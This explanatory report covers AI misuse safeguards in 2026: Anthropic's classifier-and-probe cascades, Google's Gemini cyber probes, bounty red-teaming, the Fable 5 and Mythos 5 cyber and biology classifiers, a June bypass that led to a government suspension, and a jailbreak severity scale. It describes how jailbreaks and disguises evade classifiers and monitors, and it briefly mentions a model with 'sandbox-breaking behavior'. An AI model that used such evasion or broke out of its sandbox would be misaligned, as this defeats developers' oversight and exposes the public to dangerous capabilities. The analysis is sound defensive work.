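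Training a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous later, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, because it appears once with each label. The researchers solved this by weighting each token in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the probe's score before its conversion to a probability. A token with z = 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, even in the exchange that turns dangerous. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time during training, so that a single odd word would not stop an answer.

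On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe blocked attacks almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked best. Averaging two classifiers helps more when they make different mistakes, and the probe and a text classifier agreed with each other less than two text classifiers did. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its final answer. The researchers chose the weights for the average using the same exchanges they tested it on, which biases the result in the combination's favor, although equal weights did nearly as well.

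In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's, so a very low classifier score can offset a slightly high probe score. This is useful because the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. With c₁ close to zero and p at 5.5%, the compute used in the example falls from 0.43 units to 0.055, about an eighth as much.

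Together with the earlier savings, this means the final system uses over 40 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding design Anthropic compared. It uses about 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers. Anthropic estimates that the final system needs roughly 1% of the computing used to run Claude Opus 4.

Classifiers are easy to update because they are independent of the model they monitor, but the probe is less independent. It depends on the activations of one particular model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each new model, whereas a text classifier can be used with any model.

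### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google also uses probes against misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes performed about as well as full Gemini models prompted to do the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. This work informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

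Long prompts were the main difficulty. Training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the researchers wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. A probe that averaged its scores over the entire prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens missed none of the attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on a probe that averaged scores over stretches of ten tokens and used the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts.

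Unlike in Anthropic's cascade, the probe in Google's can make the final decision to either allow or block a request. It allows requests with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores and sends the rest to a Gemini model. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when checking every request, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty overlap.

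"Fewer errors" depends on how the researchers weighted the mistakes. They counted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to block almost no ordinary users. Their probes were also much weaker against disguised requests. The probe they selected missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied only requests, so their results don't show how much an exchange classifier would have helped.

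### What the 2026 red-teaming found

Anthropic tested its final system with the same kind of bounty programme, raising the top reward to $35,000. All eight target questions concerned CBRN weapons. Participants also received practice questions with the grading checklists, so they knew what a successful answer had to contain. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. No attack produced answers to all eight questions that scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

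| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

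The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning on 1 December 2025. The classifiers ran in a *shadow deployment*, meaning they scored real exchanges without blocking any. Anthropic describes the rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when the company rebuilt the older pair of classifiers for comparison, that pair had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the drop since 2025 must therefore have come from something other than the cascade and the probe, perhaps better training data or different thresholds. These two techniques mainly reduced the computation the classifiers need.

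### What the missing universal jailbreak shows

The red-teaming is good evidence that a universal jailbreak for this system was hard to find. The participants had money at stake, knew the questions and got more guidance than a real attacker would. Someone without their skills would probably have given up much sooner, unless a more capable attacker had published a working method.

The test is much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak existed. The 1,736 hours amount to about one person's working year, and a determined group could spend far more. In the 2025 public test, the older system withstood about 2,600 hours of effort before anyone got through all eight questions, assuming participants spread their effort evenly over the week. The two tests had different questions and rules, but the older system also looked secure until shortly before it failed.

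No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade either, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic does not report a similar expert attack on the final system, so readers can't tell whether it would have resisted one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has since reported universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's request classifier for GPT-5.

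*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that such failures are unavoidable in principle, because a classifier learns the boundary between harmful and harmless text from a limited number of examples and will always misplace parts of it. CNAS still regards Anthropic's January result as a sign that developers can make attacks much harder. It proposes judging a jailbreak not only by its universality but also by factors such as how dangerous the information is, how many people could repeat the attack and whether it works on long tasks as well as single questions. Anthropic's bounty programme mostly measured how many set questions an attack could answer, and in how much detail, so an attack that answered one dangerous question perfectly would not have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

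A red-teaming result also applies only to the version of the classifier that the testers attacked. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, American and British government testers examined several versions of the classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran further bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers and used the bounties to assess an automated red-teaming system on three generations of those classifiers. The January figures do not describe the broader classifiers that Anthropic has put on newer models such as Fable 5.

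The classifiers can also fail because of the software around them. During the 2025 red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues traced an apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Because even a perfect classifier is useless if misconfigured, *Constitutional Classifiers++* recommends testing the whole service end to end.

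Anthropic was making that kind of mistake when the paper appeared, because its biology classifiers were still off on the contractor platforms. Red-teamers could not have discovered this by attacking a system with the classifiers running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover those platforms, and that the company later raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

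## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with and without cyber classifiers

Very few customers ask the weapons questions that the Constitutional Classifiers block. Cybersecurity is a harder test for classifiers because programmers and system administrators need help with it every day. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. The public could buy Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers block most offensive security work. A small group of vetted defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards.

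### One model, two products

The model belongs to a class that Anthropic ranks above its Opus models. In April 2026, Anthropic offered the first model in that class, Claude Mythos Preview, only through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The company said then that it hoped to give all its users such a model once it could reliably prevent misuse. By June it considered its safeguards good enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirects certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

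Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*, notes that Anthropic put controls around the core model without changing its capabilities. This lets the company remove the classifiers for one subject and keep those for another. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes plans for a further version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

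### Four categories of security work

Most requests about security help people protect their systems, so Anthropic does not want to block them all. After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories it trains Fable 5's classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
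| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging; analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

An *exploit* is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Exploit development counts as dual use because a penetration tester may need an exploit to prove that a flaw matters. Anthropic prohibits an activity outright when it helps attackers much more than it helps defenders. The company admits this is a matter of degree, because defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as ways to avoid detection.

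Some tasks in different categories are very similar. Anthropic classes reverse-engineering malware as benign and debugging it as prohibited, though an analyst and a malware author may ask about the same lines of code. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but classes the search for easier ones as low-risk.

That rule makes sense as policy, but it will be hard for a classifier to apply. Someone who asks a model to check a program usually doesn't know what flaws it contains, let alone which other models could find them. The classifier has to predict this from the code and the wording of the request, or act only once the answer begins to reveal the flaw. The boundary also changes whenever another developer releases a better model. Anthropic describes the categories as the classifiers' intended behaviour and did not publish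 error rates for them.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking more than it thinks is dangerous. It says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid the classifiers. Much of the low-risk category therefore falls inside the safety margin.

Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Criminals can make money from cyberattacks, so the company expected them to try hard to get past the safeguards of a model this capable. It also wanted to release the model quickly. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and it accepted that the safeguards would still be stricter than ideal. Customers would lose help with some harmless security work but get the model's other abilities sooner.

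A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. In an invented example, a classifier rates requests from 0 to 1, and truly harmful ones score at least 0.8. A certain disguise lowers every score by 0.2.

- With the threshold at 0.8, the disguise lets through harmful requests that would have scored between 0.8 and 1.
- With the threshold at 0.5, it lets through only requests that would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7, none of which is harmful.

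Anthropic calls the second outcome a *minor* jailbreak, because the attacker has got past the classifier but is still inside the margin. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, which makes it less serious than a universal one. The margin protects less well against stronger disguises. A disguise that lowered scores by 0.4 would bring any harmful request that normally scores below 0.9 under the 0.5 threshold. The margin also catches every honest request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, whether or not anyone is attacking.

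### What happens to a flagged request

Fallback makes that drawback smaller than it would be with outright refusals. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from autumn 2026, describes the procedure for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. When a classifier flags a cyber request, the software runs the request again on Opus 4.8, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers may then flag the conversation again because it still contains the original request.

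Users can turn off the automatic switch, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Companies that use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, their software receives a notice that the model has stopped instead of an answer to a flagged request.

Fallback only works as a safeguard if the second model is much less dangerous. Axios reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning abilities to complete the high-risk requests, and it has its own safeguards. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.8, so an attacker whose request falls back to it gains nothing from Fable 5. A defender still gets a competent answer, though perhaps not as good as Fable 5's.

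The classifiers on these models also check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and its stored memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious, for instance by asking for a summary of a folder containing a report on a break-in. Excluding data from training would leave this material unchecked, but it would also avoid interrupting users whose files happen to mention an exploit.

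Anthropic now also uses fallback on less capable models, with narrower rules. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and 5.5 may hand over requests to another model if they involve penetration testing, exploits, or vulnerability scans of *binaries*, the form of a program that a computer runs. Users can still ask Opus 5 and 5.5 to scan source code, the form that programmers write. Anthropic may treat the two differently because people usually have the source code of their own software but often only the binary of someone else's.

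### The evidence at launch

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This figure covers all the blocked subjects, including most of biology and chemistry. It also counts sessions rather than exchanges, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of exchanges that the company's weapons classifiers flagged. If every session had 20 exchanges, each with the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the weapons classifiers' rate. This is only a rough estimate because flags in real conversations probably cluster.

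The average is also a poor guide to what people who work in security will experience. Anthropic warns on its help page that Fable 5 can assist with routine security tasks but that users "should expect high fallback rates". Its billing rules suggest that false alarms are common in cyber. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, but only in the subjects where its false-positive rates are lowest: biology, distillation and the development of advanced AI models. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage.

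The classifiers seem to have reduced the model's performance only slightly outside the blocked subjects. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its general index even with fallback switched on, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, the next-best model. Nobody had independently evaluated Mythos 5 when the article appeared.

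For the protection itself, nearly all the launch figures came from Anthropic or from testers it had engaged:

- Anthropic ran its own hacking tests with the classifiers set to block requests instead of passing them to Opus. Fable 5 made no progress. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these tests.
- An external partner, which Anthropic does not name, sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.
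- An automated attacker had 400 turns to get the model through a short offensive task and could start again whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.
- An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.
- UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak for long tasks during a brief first round of testing.

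The last two results suggest that the testers' skill matters more than their hours. A government team with specialist knowledge apparently got further in a short time than other testers did in a thousand hours, which is a little over half of one person's working year. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

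### Keeping conversations for 30 days

A developer has to store requests to catch an attack that unfolds over many of them. Anthropic therefore required all traffic to both new models to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The stored conversations also help the company find false positives.

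Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. Anthropic stated in its developer documentation that neither model was available on those terms, and later conceded that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, warns that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now adjacent concepts.

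A bank that uses Fable 5 to review its own code has to let another company hold that code for a month, even if no classifier ever flags a request. Figures for refusals or computing do not include this drawback. Data exclusion works without such storage, although a developer might still want records for other reasons.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. In November 2026, 30-day storage was still the default, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the newest version. The company was preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs the automated monitoring on conversations that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 without any retention. For those customers, Anthropic accepted being less able to spot slow attacks, presumably because it trusts them more than the general public.

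### The suspension of June 2026

Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On Friday 12 June the government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. It required the company to cut off only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access too, even though the bypass concerned cyber safeguards that Anthropic had already lifted for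 them.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the researchers had found. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix that ended the 18-day standoff as a single filter that targets one technique.

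Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker can try more than once. At a block rate of exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would get past the classifier at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says the few responses that get through may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. A hundred attempts would also be conspicuous in the stored traffic. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

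Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier, introduced as a repair, would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's own categories treat as benign. Customers who had never asked about security were therefore more likely to lose access to Fable 5 in the middle of their work.

The episode supports the claim that developers can change classifiers quickly, since Anthropic produced a new safeguard in under three weeks without changing the main model. But keeping the safeguard separate from the model also made the government's concern plausible. Fable 5 was known to have the abilities of Mythos 5, so any gap in the classifiers raised the question of how many of those abilities someone could use.

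### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic thought the bypass had given the researchers access to very little. When it reran the report's examples, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had entered the safety margin but exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process.

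The exploit demonstration fits this account less well than the vulnerabilities do. Under Anthropic's own categories, finding a flaw that other tools can find is low-risk, but developing an exploit is high-risk and the classifiers should block it. Judged by the type of task, the bypass therefore went beyond the margin in at least one case, even though it gave an attacker nothing new. This is possible because the categories mostly sort requests by type of task, while an attacker gains only from what other tools can't do.

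Less is known about the government's view. According to Anthropic, the order gave no details of the national security concern, and officials had at first offered only verbal evidence. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that his side had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording suggests the government thought it had a say in the release, but it doesn't show how dangerous officials considered the bypass. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

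There is still a reasonable case for caution, because officials who learned of a working bypass three days after the launch could not have known whether it would extend to more dangerous tasks. Comparing the bypass's first results with those of weaker models shows that they were harmless, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker might have done next with the same idea. Two weeks of joint investigation apparently resolved that concern for the government.

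Outside observers paid more attention to the precedent than to the bypass. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider how they would establish their users' nationality. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* said questions remained about the tighter safeguards and about how anyone would assess future jailbreaks.

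As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Access for other governments has been less consistent. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, but Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release.

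### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no common way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four axes:

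- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available, including other AI models.
- *Breadth*: how many different offensive tasks it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

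Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different kinds of expertise. A jailbreak has a high capability gain if its output would speed up an expert hacker. It is easy to weaponise if someone can use it without being good at prompting language models. A jailbreak could have either property without the other. For example, it could produce excellent exploits but need days of patient prompting.

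The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. People can't lower this level, but they can raise it if the sum seems to understate the danger, for example because a narrow, unreliable jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known the technique is.

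Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does the same today rates CJS-0 because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would probably also rate CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The finding that led to two models being taken offline worldwide would then have counted as informative under Anthropic's own draft. That is a reason for governments to form their own view of how to set the baseline. Anthropic and its partners sell the products that such a scale would keep on the market, though they would also have to accept its ratings when a jailbreak turned out to be serious.

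Measuring severity against available tools also means that if a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 that reach the same abilities immediately become less severe. Each rating would be accurate, since attackers could use the competitor's model instead. But attackers' abilities could still rise steadily while every jailbreak is accurately rated low, and no single developer's jailbreak would be responsible.

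Anthropic's draft turns ideas similar to those of CNAS into a score that could determine how a company responds. Anthropic says it will begin deploying countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels day and night. It has also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

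### Verifying the defenders

Anthropic initially said it would block high-risk work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. Its main way of doing so is the Cyber Verification Program, which began in April 2026 with an earlier model, Opus 4.7. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes how the security practitioner Graham Helton triggered that model's new safeguards when he asked for help with configuration options for a programming tool. Many others in the profession have made similar complaints.

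The programme had a single level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three and included the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the following terms:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
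| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic also lists incident response and malware analysis as benign uses that the classifiers aren't supposed to block, so Defense Access seems to be partly a remedy for false positives. Red Team Access allows work that Anthropic deliberately blocks for the public. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Some activities remain off limits in all three tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

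To pass the checks, applicants must provide evidence of context that isn't available to a classifier. An individual may have to show a passport and take a live photograph. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can submit evidence of an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A small firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates and supply proof of recent work. Anthropic offers Red Team Access only to organisations, so independent penetration testers cannot get it.

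Approved accounts are a new target for thieves because they have fewer safeguards. In April, contractors had already used an API key to reach Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers. Organisations in the programme must replace their keys at least every seven days, and Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. Anthropic also requires data retention by default and forbids members from sharing their access with customers without separate approval.

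Defenders can also get some of the benefit without verification. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the programme can use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Here Anthropic restricts the task instead of checking the person, so it has to guess much less about what a user wants.

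### Fable 5.2 and the position in November 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again presents one underlying model in two versions. Users get access to Mythos through the verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, while Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation for the public.

It blocks much less overall. In early testing Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These figures also give a rough idea of where the blocks had been. If nearly all of them concerned one subject or the other, and a share *c* concerned cybersecurity, then

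0.60 × *c* + 0.40 × (1 − *c*) = 0.55

so *c* is 0.75. About three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would have been in cybersecurity, and about two-thirds of those that remain on Fable 5.2. The percentages are rounded, and the company also blocks some requests on other subjects, so the true shares could differ a good deal.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the classifiers have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, because moving the threshold alone would have let more harmful requests through. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI, the research organisation METR and the company Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. The article gives no independent measurement of the classifiers, so the claim of equal robustness rests on Anthropic's word.

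Flagged cyber requests on Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, the fallback model used in June, while flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5. Because the main model has improved since June, the gap between full and fallback answers on security work has grown. In Anthropic's test of rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, about 200 more. Defenders with verified access get that improvement, as would an attacker who bypassed Fable 5.2's classifiers.

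## Claude Fable 5 in biology: from blocking nearly everything to a narrower classifier

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic intended its cyber classifiers to allow ordinary debugging, but it deliberately made almost no such exceptions in biology. A user who asked for help with a blood test result or a school lesson on cells could get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, just like a user who asked about a dangerous virus. Anthropic spent much of the next two months narrowing the biology block.

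### Why a narrow block was no longer enough

On earlier models, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a small selection of questions about biological weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, because it had become worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky biological research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

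Each reason makes the other more serious. A novice who wants a weapon probably has to ask about weapons, but a trained team can ask for help with one difficult step, which may look like any other laboratory problem. A capable model can now provide that help. Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

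Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* discusses two cases that Anthropic itself handled in May 2026, shortly before the launch, and published in September. One involved a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In the other case, a researcher backed by a credible institution planned work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help had been mainly clerical.

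Neither case shows that anyone was building a weapon, and the second suggests that the models of the time added little. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* mentions that some people were sceptical of the findings. Still, a narrow classifier is least likely to stop users like these, because they were scientists asking for scientific help.

### The test on gene-therapy viruses

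Anthropic's main published example of the models' new abilities involves adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which are used to deliver gene therapies. Developers alter these viruses to improve delivery, but an altered virus is useless if its outer shell no longer assembles. Anthropic asked various AI models to predict how particular genetic changes would affect assembly. The altered viruses came from Dyno Therapeutics, which had not published its results.

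The Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated protein language models, which developers train on biological sequences specifically for such work. Anthropic had not trained the Mythos-class models for the task, and they relied only on their general reasoning about biology.

The results were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them. The models must have drawn on a wider understanding of how proteins and viruses work. Removing only texts about dangerous pathogens might have left most of that understanding in place, but Anthropic did not test this by training a model without those texts.

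The test also covers only a small part of what designing a dangerous virus would involve. Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. A designer would have to get harder traits right too, and then make the virus work in a laboratory.

Anthropic's drug-design results come closer to covering a whole project. Mythos 5 had protein design software but no human help, and in one study it matched or beat skilled people. It chose where on a target a new protein should bind, ran the tools and recovered when something failed. It produced strong candidates for nine of the 14 targets. These are the company's own assessments, and a strong candidate is still far from a medicine. By August, Anthropic was saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift".

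### Vaccines, snake venom and the limits of reading a request

A classifier cannot separate good requests from bad ones by looking for dangerous organisms, since live-vaccine researchers grow pathogens too. Looking for dangerous effects doesn't work either. Anthropic explains that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. They wanted the same property that made the venom dangerous, so a pharmacologist could ask the same question about it as a poisoner.

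In cybersecurity, some of the missing context can be checked, such as whether a company has authorised a penetration test, but biologists may disagree about a project even when they know who is doing it and why. Wain-Hobson, who writes regularly about risky virology, argues that experiments to make viruses more dangerous produce nothing useful, and that the only reason to do them today is to threaten or cause harm. Yet he points out that established scientists published bird-flu experiments of this kind in 2012 and 2013. Whoever writes a classifier's rules has to take a side in that dispute or block the whole area, and Anthropic chose to block it.

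### Releasing first and refining later

As with cybersecurity, Anthropic chose to release the model early rather than wait for more precise classifiers. It thought refining the biology classifiers first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and accountants.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but defended the decision. He argued that users were never going to get the model without safeguards. If Anthropic had waited for precise classifiers, users would have had Opus for every request, so he considered sending a small share of requests to Opus an improvement.

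This is convincing for someone who asks about biology now and then. Biologists were also no worse off than the month before, but they missed out on something that others had. By Anthropic's account, its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold. Outside drug developers were getting answers from Opus 4.8 at the time.

Anthropic announced in June that it would start its own drug programmes, in areas that Business Standard describes as financially unattractive to traditional companies. It has also built a laboratory for physical experiments, though a spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said the company was "always balancing" faster progress in medicine against the risk. The safety case for the block does not depend on any commercial motive. But Anthropic may end up competing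 with some of the biologists whose access to the strongest model it controls, which is a reason to want outsiders to check its decisions.

### The August 2026 revision

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced the launch classifier with a narrower one. The work had taken several weeks:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution and described the harmless uses it should allow in much more detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
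3. Anthropic produced new training data from the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research while allowing more harmless requests.

As with the repair in June, Anthropic did not have to change the main model. In its tests, the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected the biggest difference in everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and said healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

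The 85% is a count of fallbacks, so it includes correct blocks as well as mistakes. In an invented example, the launch classifier produces 1,000 biology fallbacks, of which 900 are harmless requests and 100 are dual-use or harmful. After the revision, 150 fallbacks remain. That could happen in at least two ways:

- The new classifier still catches all 100 of the requests it should catch. The other 50 fallbacks are false positives, 94% fewer than before.
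- It catches only 70 of them. The other 80 fallbacks are false positives, 91% fewer than before, and 30 dual-use or harmful requests now reach Fable 5.

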